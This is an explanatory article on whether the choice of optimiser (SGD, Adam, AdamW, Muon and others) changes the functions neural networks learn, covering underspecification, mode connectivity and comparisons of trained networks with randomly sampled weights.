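# Does the choice of optimiser change what a neural network learns?

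## What an optimiser does and what counts as the same solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns inputs, such as photographs or text, into the right outputs. The optimiser is the procedure that sets them, and engineers can choose among several. Researchers still disagree about whether the choice affects the finished network or only how long training takes and how much it costs.

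Training lowers the loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on the training examples. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight alone increases. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height of the ground. Training moves downhill on this landscape, and a minimum is a point from which no small move leads lower. Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the same share for examples kept out of training.

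### The update rules

Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against the gradient, with a step size (or learning rate) $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient with $g_t$, the gradient on a small random batch of examples, which is cheaper and noisier:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous move, so that the walk keeps some of its direction:

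$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t + \beta(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

Adam, the work of Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gives each weight its own step length. It keeps a running average of the gradient, $m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t$, and another of its square, $v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$, and divides the one by the root of the other (the hats below mark a correction for the first few steps, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero):

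$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

A weight whose gradient holds steady at 0.001 therefore moves about as fast as one whose gradient holds steady at 10. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, a small proportional shrinking of every weight at every step, at a rate $\lambda$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

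Muon, from Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, works on whole matrices of weights. Any matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. Muon accumulates the gradient matrices $G_t$ into a momentum matrix $B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t$, then sets all its nonzero singular values to one:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\mathrm{Orth}(B_t), \qquad \mathrm{Orth}(P\Sigma Q^\top) = PQ^\top$$

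If the momentum matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, both become 1 in the update, so a weak direction in the gradient moves the weights as far as a strong one. *MeqMuon* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026) explains that in practice a short iteration only approximates this equalising. Muon updates only the two-dimensional weight matrices of the hidden layers (those between input and output), and AdamW updates everything else, so a "Muon-trained" language model is trained with two optimisers. Shi and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the large models trained with Muon.

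Shampoo (Gupta, Koren and Singer, 2018) belongs to the same family. Before each step, it multiplies the gradient by preconditioners, which are matrices that rescale and mix the gradient's entries. For an ordinary weight matrix, it keeps one preconditioner for the rows and one for the columns. Unlike Adam, which treats each weight separately, Shampoo takes account of how the gradients of different weights vary together. Kevin Frans's notes, *Matrix Optimizers*, show that without the averaging over past steps, Shampoo's update becomes Muon's.

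Some methods use no gradient. Evolutionary search tries random changes to the weights, scores each one and moves towards those that scored better. Random sampling draws complete sets of weights at random and keeps those that fit the data, so the result cannot depend on a path through the loss landscape.

### One minimum or many

Suppose a model has one weight and the loss is $(w-3)^2$. The slope is zero at $w=3$ and nowhere else. A gradient rule without weight decay can come to rest only where the slope is zero, so every such rule that settles at all settles at 3, and the rules differ only in how long they take. The same reasoning covers a bowl in a million dimensions. (Weight decay complicates it slightly, because it drags the resting point towards zero by an amount that depends on the rule.)

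The argument requires a single minimum, which a convex (bowl-shaped) loss may not have. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, pointed out that a linear model with more weights than training examples has infinitely many perfect solutions if it has any, and that different algorithms can reach different ones from the same start. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. The gradient on $w_2$ is always twice that on $w_1$, so gradient descent from zero moves $w_2$ twice as far as $w_1$ and stops at (1, 2), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Adam divides out the difference in gradient size, so it moves both weights equally and stops at about (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0), the gradient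 descent solution predicts 1 and the Adam solution predicts about 1.67.

Neural networks have this surplus of weights, and their loss landscapes are not convex. They also have symmetries, such as swapping two hidden units along with their connections, which changes the weights but not the function. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) add in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that training seems to begin with a short phase of jumping between basins before it settles into one. Different update rules can take different routes through that phase and end in different basins.

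### Levels at which two solutions can agree

Two networks can have different weights and still do the same job, so a difference in weights may not matter. Whether the networks count as the same solution depends on what is compared. Researchers can compare the weights, the predictions on familiar inputs (those that resemble the training data) or the predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They can also compare the networks' representations, which are the patterns of activity that inputs produce in the hidden layers, or train both networks further in the same way and see whether they change alike.

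Two networks with the same architecture and the same weights also match at every other level, provided that any further training starts with the same running averages. Otherwise, a match at one level guarantees little about the next. The table below compares four networks, each with two inputs, two hidden units that add up weighted inputs, and one output. In the training data the two inputs are always equal and the target is their sum. All four networks have zero training loss. The last two columns give their outputs after one further step of gradient descent (step size 0.1, loss equal to half the squared error) on a single new example, the input (1, 0) with target 0.

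| Network | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output | At (1, 1) | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) | At (1, 0) after the step | At (0, 1) after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2x_1$ | 0 | $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| B | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1+h_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| C | $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | $h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| D | $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | $h_1+3h_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.9 |

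A and B give the same output on every familiar input but different outputs whenever the two input values differ. B and C compute the same function everywhere but represent inputs differently. B's hidden units respond differently to (1, 0) and (0, 1), while C's respond identically to both. Because of this, the extra training step leaves B's output at (0, 1) unchanged but lowers C's from 1 to 0.9, a small example of forgetting. C and D have the same output and hidden activity on every possible input and differ only in the outgoing weight of a silent unit, but one identical step takes C to 0.81 and D to −0.09.

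Equal test error is a weaker condition than agreement in predictions. Two classifiers that each get 10% of the test examples wrong can disagree on up to 20% of them.

### Speed, weights or behaviour

The weakest claim about the choice of optimiser is that it changes only the speed of training. A stronger claim is that it changes the network's weights but not its behaviour, and the strongest is that it changes the behaviour too.

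The view that optimisers differ only in speed appears more in how people measure them than in what people argue. Gupta and colleagues presented Shampoo as converging considerably faster. Jordan and colleagues claim a gain of more than 30% in sample efficiency for Muon, and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post on Tri Dao's blog, says Muon needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss. Frans's notes rank optimisers by validation loss (the loss on held-out text) and by the steps they need to match Adam; in his test on a small language model, Muon needed 90 to 95% as many steps as Adam. These comparisons don't test whether the finished models differ.

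Pascanu and colleagues describe how this habit arose. Early critics of neural networks expected training to get stuck in bad minima. When large networks trained well anyway, theory and experiments suggested that their loss landscapes were almost convex and that most minima performed about as well as the best. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, found that the loss fell steadily along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, a result that Frankle later questioned. If every minimum is good enough, a new optimiser can improve only on how quickly training reaches one.

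The best evidence for the view that changing the optimiser changes a network's weights but hardly changes its behaviour comes from *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues. They trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying the architecture, optimiser, step size, batch size and other settings. From about 150,000 snapshots taken during training, they built a map in which networks lie close together when they assign similar probabilities to the same images. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances. Networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths across the map, but changing the optimiser had little effect on the paths.

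Mao and colleagues found this striking regularity using only SGD, SGD with Nesterov momentum, and Adam, not Muon or Shampoo. The map also used training images, on which every successful run must end near the correct labels. Their large residual networks and their fully connected networks had median training errors of 0.0% and 1.5%, but median test errors of 9.6% and 39.7%. Architecture causes that gap, not the optimiser, but it shows that networks can nearly agree on training images and still differ widely on new ones.

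Pascanu and colleagues argue that, in general, the choice of optimiser changes behaviour too. In their view, an architecture fixes which functions a network could represent, and the optimiser narrows these to the functions that training can reach. An engineer might therefore choose an optimiser for the kind of solution it tends to produce, such as one with few active weights or one that forgets less, even if training is slower. This is a position paper, and they describe its examples, which include small experiments on forgetting, as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. They also concede that a suitable rewriting of the model's weights might achieve whatever a change of optimiser can, but reply that the optimiser is sometimes easier to change, especially when someone else has already trained the model and its architecture is fixed.

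Others argued before them that the choice of optimiser changes a network's behaviour, and more specific evidence has appeared since. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that Adam and related optimisers did worse than SGD on new data even when their training loss was as low or lower. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, that extrapolates to related but unseen data after training with SGD but not after training with Muon. Neither result strictly contradicts Mao and colleagues' map, because both concern data outside the training set. Much of the dispute depends on which level of agreement people mean.

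### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Two runs of the same optimiser produce different weights and somewhat different predictions if their random seeds differ, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. We can therefore attribute a difference between Adam and Muon to the optimiser only if it exceeds the seed baseline, which is the difference between two Adam runs with different seeds.

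Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, turn it into a ratio. They measure the distance between two networks as the root-mean-square difference of their predictions on the same held-out inputs. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the average distance between repeated runs within optimisers A and B, and $C_{AB}$ the average distance between a run of A and a run of B. Then

$$R_{AB} = \frac{C_{AB}}{(W_A+W_B)/2}$$

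A ratio near one means that switching optimiser changes the result about as much as switching seed. When Cortesi and colleagues trained fully connected networks to forecast how much share prices will swing, the difference between runs was 0.0400 within Adam, 0.0119 within Muon and 0.0539 across the two, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio is partly this high because Muon's runs are so alike, which lowers the average within-optimiser difference. Dividing by the larger within-optimiser difference instead gives 1.35, still clearly above one. For transformers, this stricter ratio was 1.08, with an uncertainty range from 0.89 to 1.31, so the optimiser's effect could not be distinguished from the seed's. Cortesi and colleagues also ran a sharper test, which gave both optimisers the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order.

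Results also depend on when training stops. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the landscape. The two perform similarly on test data if training stops early, but L-BFGS can reduce the training loss much further and then overfits, fitting the training examples more closely but doing worse on new ones. Someone comparing the two after a fixed number of steps could mistake this overfitting for a difference in which solutions the methods tend to find.

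*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep-learning system by its architecture, data, objective (the loss) and learning rule. Changing the optimiser changes how training moves across the loss landscape, while changing the data or the objective changes the landscape. If one language model learns from written answers by gradient descent and another learns from reward scores by evolutionary search, they differ in training signal as well as optimiser, so comparing them cannot show which of the two caused a difference in what they learned.

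Weight decay can be part of either the optimiser or the loss. One can shrink the weights inside the update rule, as AdamW does, or add a penalty on their squared size, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, to the loss. The two are equivalent for plain SGD, because the penalty adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient and the update becomes $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta_t - \eta g_t$. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that they are not equivalent for Adam. Adam's division also rescales the penalty's gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they would under true decay, and in general no choice of penalty strength reproduces true decay. The usual software libraries offered only the penalty. Moving the decay into the update rule cut Adam's test error on image tasks by about 15% in relative terms and made it competitive with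 SGD with momentum. Loshchilov and Hutter concluded that the penalty had been a major cause of Adam's poor performance on new data, which Wilson and colleagues had attributed to adaptive step sizes.

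## How many solutions fit the same data

A neural network always has many solutions, but many of them are different weight settings that compute exactly the same function. The choice of optimiser can affect what the network learns when different functions fit the data equally well.

### Different weights, same function

Swapping hidden units along with their connections does not change the function a network computes. A layer of 64 units can be ordered in 64! ways, so about $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ weight settings compute the same function. A second hidden layer of the same size raises the count to about $1.6 \times 10^{178}$.

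Reordering the units in a layer changes neither the function a network computes nor how it learns. Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all treat the units of a layer alike, so two networks that differ only in the order of their units will still differ only in that order after identical further training.

Networks built from ReLU units have another symmetry. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(z,0)$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of its inputs. Doubling all its incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, call this a continuous symmetry because the equivalent weight settings form an unbroken curve, whereas reorderings are separate points.

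Rescaling leaves a network's predictions unchanged but affects its further training. In a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = a\max(wx, 0)$, the settings $w=1, a=1$ and $w=10, a=0.1$ compute the same function. Suppose both networks take one step of gradient descent on the input 1 with target 0, using a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. The output at 1 falls from 1 to 0.81 in the first network, but to −8.99 in the second, because the gradient on $a$ is ten times larger there.

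### Different functions that tie on the data

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. In linear regression, each independent training example removes one dimension of freedom, so a model with 1,000 weights and 200 independent examples has an 800-dimensional space of exact fits. Any two of these fits have different weights, so they give different predictions on some inputs. Neural networks have no such simple count, and their exact fits include reordered and rescaled copies of the same network, which make identical predictions.

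In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from a structural fault, in which the wrong behaviour improves performance on the data. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks help to predict the diagnosis, so any network that predicts it as accurately as possible will use them, and a different optimiser would not fix the problem unless it fitted the data less well.

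In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a network could do equally well with or without the shortcut, and something other than the data determines which it learns. Retraining can distinguish the two situations, because a structural fault should reappear in every run, while underspecification makes runs differ on stress tests, which are sets of inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary test error misses. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records when they changed only the random seed. Their result shows that the data leave room for the optimiser to affect what a network learns, but not how large the effect of changing optimisers is.

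### How researchers look for a path between two solutions

Much of what researchers know about the arrangement of solutions comes from moving between them. The simplest route mixes the weights of two trained networks, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, in gradually changing proportions:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

One then measures the loss at points along this straight line. The loss barrier is the largest rise above the level that the two ends would lead one to expect:

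$$\max_{t}\;\Big[L(\theta(t)) - (1-t)L(\theta_A) - tL(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Two solutions are linearly connected if the barrier on the straight line between them is close to zero, and connected in the broader sense if a curved or bent path of low loss joins them. Both cases are called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a minimum that training has found. Zhao and colleagues credit two groups, led by Garipov and by Draxler, with discovering in 2018 that low-loss curves often exist between separately trained networks.

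The straight line between two networks in weight space can cross a barrier of higher loss even when both networks compute the same function. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU units with incoming weights 1 and −1 computes the absolute value of its input. Swapping the two units gives a second network that computes the same function. Halfway between the two networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

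The remedy is to align the units before mixing the weights. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes how to reorder B's units, which leaves B's function unchanged, so that the straight line from A to the reordered B has low loss. Trying all 64! orderings is infeasible, but an algorithm can pair up units with similar weights. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, once reordering is allowed for, all the minima that SGD finds are linearly connected. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa's *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presented three alignment algorithms, which joined independently trained large ResNets, a common type of image-recognition network, with no barrier and in seconds to minutes.

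The conjecture has not held up everywhere. The *Git Re-Basin* algorithms did not reliably connect narrow networks, and the paper concluded that permutations are only part of the explanation. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of connectivity after reordering. In the weak version, every pair of networks has some reordering that connects it. In the strong version, each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others at once, which would put all the solutions in one valley. Success with individual pairs supports only the weak version. Entezari and colleagues conjectured a property that differs from both versions but implies the strong one.

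Reordering also doesn't remove barriers caused by rescaling. In the one-unit network above, $w=10, a=0.1$ and $w=0.1, a=10$ both output 1 for an input of 1, but the midpoint between them outputs about 25.5. More extreme factors can make this barrier arbitrarily large. A curved path that keeps the product of $w$ and $a$ fixed has no barrier.

### Connected solutions can compute different functions

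Networks along a path of low loss all fit the data, but they may disagree on other inputs. In the linear model described earlier, gradient descent reaches the weights (1, 2) and Adam reaches about (1.67, 1.67). Both points lie on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$, and every point on that line fits the training example perfectly, so the two solutions are linearly connected with no barrier. Moving along the line from the gradient descent solution to the Adam solution, the prediction for the new input (1, 0) rises steadily from 1 to 1.67.

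Barriers are no more reliable as evidence that networks behave differently, although Zhao and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which barriers and different behaviour did occur together. Juneja and colleagues found that language models with no straight low-loss path between them used different strategies to generalise. Lubana and colleagues found that a missing path indicated that the models relied on different attributes of the input.

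*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) shows the opposite pattern. Konda trained 50 small transformers to tell whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or rank 1. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank is zero if the equation has finitely many rational solutions and higher if it has infinitely many. The input for each curve was 128 numbers, which come from counting the equation's solutions in modular arithmetic. All 50 runs used AdamW with the same settings and differed only in their random seed.

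Konda then measured accuracy along the straight line between the weights of each of the 1,225 pairs of networks, without aligning their units. At the worst point on each line, accuracy was 18 to 89 percentage points below 100%, with a mean of 56. Mean accuracy at these points was therefore about 44%, no better than guessing. Yet the two trained networks in a pair gave the same answer on 99.2% of test curves on average, and no pair agreed on less than 98.8%.

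High accuracy alone explains much of this agreement. Each network was wrong on about 0.9% of the test curves, so two of them could disagree on at most about 1.8%. They disagreed on 0.8%, which means a typical pair shared roughly half of its errors. Independent errors this rare would almost never coincide, so the networks resemble each other more than their accuracy alone would explain. They were also similar internally. All 50 attended mainly to the prime-numbered positions in the input, whose values determine the rest. A linear formula applied to each network's final internal state could recover most of the variation in a quantity that number theorists link to rank.

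Konda concludes that all the networks effectively compute the same function and attributes the barriers to the symmetries of the architecture. The evidence is good for familiar inputs, but the test set contained no deliberately unusual ones, and 60% of its curves had the same 128 numbers and the same rank as a curve in the training set. AdamW was the only optimiser used, so the experiment provides a baseline for how much networks differ between random seeds but cannot show whether Muon would have learned the same function.

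### The solutions open to AdamW and Muon

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, ask whether solutions from different optimisers are connected. Weight decay is known to limit where each optimiser can settle. With weight decay $\lambda$, AdamW can converge only to solutions in which no weight is larger than $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. For Muon, the same limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix (and to the Euclidean length of the output weights, if these form a single vector). Zhang and colleagues define an optimiser's solution set as all the exact fits within its limit. This set contains every exact fit to which the optimiser can converge, but training runs may end in some parts of it more often than others.

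Their first result concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Let $P$ be the number of different on-off patterns a single unit can produce across the training inputs as its weights vary. If the layer has at least $4P$ units, Muon's solution set is connected, meaning that any two solutions in it are joined by a path of networks that all fit the data exactly and respect the limit.

The proof constructs the path. If two units switch on for the same training inputs and have output weights of the same sign, one can gradually absorb the other without changing any training output or breaking the limit. At most $2P$ active units remain after all such mergers, which leaves at least half the layer idle. One can therefore move network A's active units into one half of the layer and B's into the other, then fade A out while fading B in. Multiplying both layers of A's weights by $\sqrt{1-t}$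 and both layers of B's by $\sqrt{t}$ gives

$$f_t(x) = (1-t)\,f_A(x) + t\,f_B(x)$$

$f_A$ and $f_B$ are equal on the training inputs, so the output on those inputs stays the same along the path. On any other input, the output changes gradually from A's answer to B's. The theorem therefore guarantees a path between solutions even when they behave very differently on new data.

AdamW's set is also connected in a wide enough layer, though the required width depends on the weight decay as well as the data. These widths are impractically large. For 100 training inputs in general position with ten features each, $P$ is about $3.8 \times 10^{12}$, so the Muon result applies only to layers with at least 15 trillion units.

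In wide layers, the AdamW and Muon solution sets may or may not overlap. Raising Muon's weight decay while holding AdamW's fixed shrinks Muon's set, and the two sets may eventually separate. Even then, a path of zero loss joins them, but part of it runs through solutions outside both optimisers' limits.

### A narrow network where the two optimisers separate

Narrow layers allow a sharper separation. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset in which the training inputs come in pairs, $x$ and $-x$, and every target is 1. The network has two hidden units. A ReLU unit can respond to $x$ or to $-x$ but not to both, so for each pair, one unit must respond to $x$ and the other to $-x$.

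With 16 input features and 16 pairs, there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to do this, and each gives a separate piece of the zero-loss set. Moving within a piece only rescales the units, which leaves the function unchanged, and swapping the units turns each piece into another with the same function. So 32,768 different functions fit the data perfectly, all of the form $\lvert c \cdot x\rvert$. With suitable weight decay, AdamW's limit leaves only one of these functions, and Muon's leaves only a different one. The table gives both functions for one version of the dataset.

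| | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Function | $\lvert x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{16}\rvert$ | $2\lvert x_1\rvert$ |
| Largest coefficient | 1 | 2 |
| Euclidean length of the coefficients | 4 | 2 |
| Output on every training input | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (1, 0, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Output at (0, 1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 0 |

AdamW's limit on individual weights favours many small coefficients, so its solution uses all 16 features. Muon's limit in this example depends on the overall length of the coefficient vector. A vector with one coefficient of 2 is shorter than one with sixteen coefficients of 1, so Muon's solution uses only the first feature.

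No path of zero loss connects the two functions, even if the units are reordered. To get from one to the other, a unit has to switch from responding to some training input $x$ to responding to $-x$. At the switch it responds to neither, and the other unit can respond to only one of them. The network then outputs 0 for an example whose target is 1, so half the squared error is at least ½.

This is the clearest case in which the choice of optimiser selects among functions that fit the data equally well, but it depends on finely tuned weight decay. In the 16-feature version, the separation requires a weight decay between about 0.97 and 1 for AdamW and between about 0.43 and 0.5 for Muon. At 0.1, the value that worked best for AdamW in Zhang and colleagues' language-model experiments, both limits allow solutions from all 65,536 pieces. The theorem also describes which solutions the limits permit,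 rather than the results of training runs.

### Paths between language models

Zhang and colleagues also trained small language models with the GPT-2 architecture on five text datasets, tuning the step size and weight decay separately for each optimiser. Before connecting two models, they aligned the hidden units and attention heads. They also allowed for another symmetry of transformers, in which rotating the vector passed between layers leaves the function unchanged if the neighbouring weights rotate to match.

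Straight lines between two models trained with the same optimiser still had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 in validation loss, for models whose loss was roughly 3 to 4. Zhang and colleagues then put a bend in the middle of the path and trained the weights at the bend to reduce the loss, which lowered the barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. Because the bend was itself trained, the result shows that a low-loss path exists, but not that the two original models were close together.

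A bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model worked about as well. In a larger GPT-2 trained on the One Billion Word dataset, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and at most 3.55 at the reported points along the path. The barrier was therefore about 0.06, the same as the average barrier between smaller models trained on this dataset with one optimiser and different seeds. By this measure, changing the optimiser separates two models no more than changing the seed does.

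Zhang and colleagues found that the weight matrices differed in stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank is low if a few directions dominate the matrix and high if many contribute equally. In the layer they examined, it was 60.6 for the AdamW model and 139.9 for the Muon model. It stayed roughly constant on paths between two models trained with the same optimiser. On the path from AdamW to Muon it rose steadily, passing 100.3 at the midpoint, while the loss hardly changed. Validation loss on familiar text therefore gives almost no sign of a large change in the weights.

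There is some sign that behaviour changes along the AdamW-to-Muon paths when models are tested on text they had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that the intermediate models nearly always had a lower loss on such a dataset than the weighted average of the two end models' losses. They suggest that mixing solutions from different optimisers may help models cope with new kinds of data. However, they describe this gain only for paths between optimisers. Without the same test on paths between two AdamW models, the benefit could come from blending any two models, or from the extra training at the bend.

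## What random sampling of weights shows about architecture and data

Many functions can fit the same training data, yet training usually finds one that also works on new data. The optimiser may steer the network towards such functions, or they may be so common among the functions that fit that almost any method would find one. Researchers try to separate these explanations by comparing trained networks with networks whose weights they draw at random.

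### Guess-and-check

The simplest form of random sampling is called guess-and-check. The experimenter draws weights from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian, until a network fits every training example, then measures that network's accuracy on test examples.

The chance of ending with a particular function depends only on its volume, which is the share of the weight distribution that produces it. In Bayesian terms, the distribution from which the weights are sampled is the prior, and the distribution of the sampled networks that fit the training data is the posterior. If these networks do better than chance on new data, their advantage comes from the architecture, the prior and the data. If gradient descent does better still, the extra accuracy comes from the optimiser.

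In 2022 Chiang and colleagues used random sampling of weights to argue for what they called the volume hypothesis, which holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't. If this is right, any optimiser that fits the data without seeking out solutions that generalise poorly should generalise well, though different optimisers could still reach different functions.

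Guess-and-check is extremely slow. With two classes, a classifier that flips a coin for each example fits 16 training examples once in 65,536 attempts on average, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. Random networks may do somewhat better or worse than coin flips, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the size of the training set.

### Why simple functions take up more room

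Drawing weights uniformly makes some functions more likely than others. One example is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 functions that assign an output of 0 or 1 to each of the four possible input pairs. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are uniform between −1 and 1, these functions have the following probabilities.

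| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.1% |
| Always 1 | 27.1% |
| Copy the first input | 4.2% |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 2.1% |
| 1 only if the inputs differ | 0% |

The two constant functions take up more than half of the weight space. The function that requires both inputs is rare because $b$ must be negative enough to outweigh either weight alone, but not both together. No setting of this unit can detect whether the inputs differ.

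Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the same effect in a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven binary inputs give 128 possible input patterns and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. They drew up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The function ranked $r$ by frequency had a probability close to

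$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})}$$

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. The formula implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can confirm only the top of that range. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that their 128 outputs, written in a row, were repetitive enough to compress well.

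To explain this, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a result from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of its shortest description. For a function $f$ with approximate complexity $\tilde K(f)$, the result gives

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. The reasoning is that an architecture has a short description. If a function comes up often in random draws, one can therefore specify it briefly by describing the architecture and giving the function's place in the frequency ranking. A function with no short description cannot come up often. The bound works in one direction only, so a simple function may still be rare.

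A bias towards simple functions helps a network generalise only if the pattern in the data is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their small network generalised poorly when the target was a complex, random-looking function. They expect real problems to have more structure, which would make the architecture's bias useful.

They also used the probability of fitting the training set to bound the error on new data. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that a random network fits all $m$ training examples, and $\epsilon$ the average error of the networks that do. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

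$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

The more easily random networks fit the training labels, the lower this formula's upper bound on error. For 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, split into two classes, the bound for a convolutional network was 13.4%, while trained networks had an average error of 2.3%. A bound of 13.4% implies that roughly one random network in $10^{620}$ fits all the labels. If the labels were assigned by coin flips, the figure would be one in $10^{3010}$. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the measured error was 32.0%.

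Strictly speaking, the bound applies only to random sampling. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the zero-error solutions almost uniformly by volume.

### How closely SGD resembles random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this assumption by comparing two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f\mid S)$ is the probability that training from a random start ends at $f$. $P_{\mathrm{B}}(f\mid S)$ is the probability that guess-and-check ends there, which is the function's share of the volume of all the functions that fit:

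$$P_{\mathrm{B}}(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{f' \text{ fits } S} P(f')}$$

In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They identified a function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They trained a million networks with SGD, stopping each as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each set of 100 answers occurred.

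Mingard and colleagues could not run guess-and-check with 10,000 training examples, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process. When a network is very wide, its outputs under random weights follow a calculable joint Gaussian distribution. The team conditioned this distribution on the training data and drew a million functions from it.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. By contrast, more than half of the $10^{30}$ possible functions get between 47 and 53 of the 100 test images wrong, and only about one in $10^{25}$ gets three or fewer wrong.

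Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser has a secondary effect. They found the same broad agreement for Adam and three related optimisers. Adam and Adagrad produced very similar distributions of functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. These secondary effects can still matter in practice. When they increased Adam's batch size from 32 to 512, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67%.

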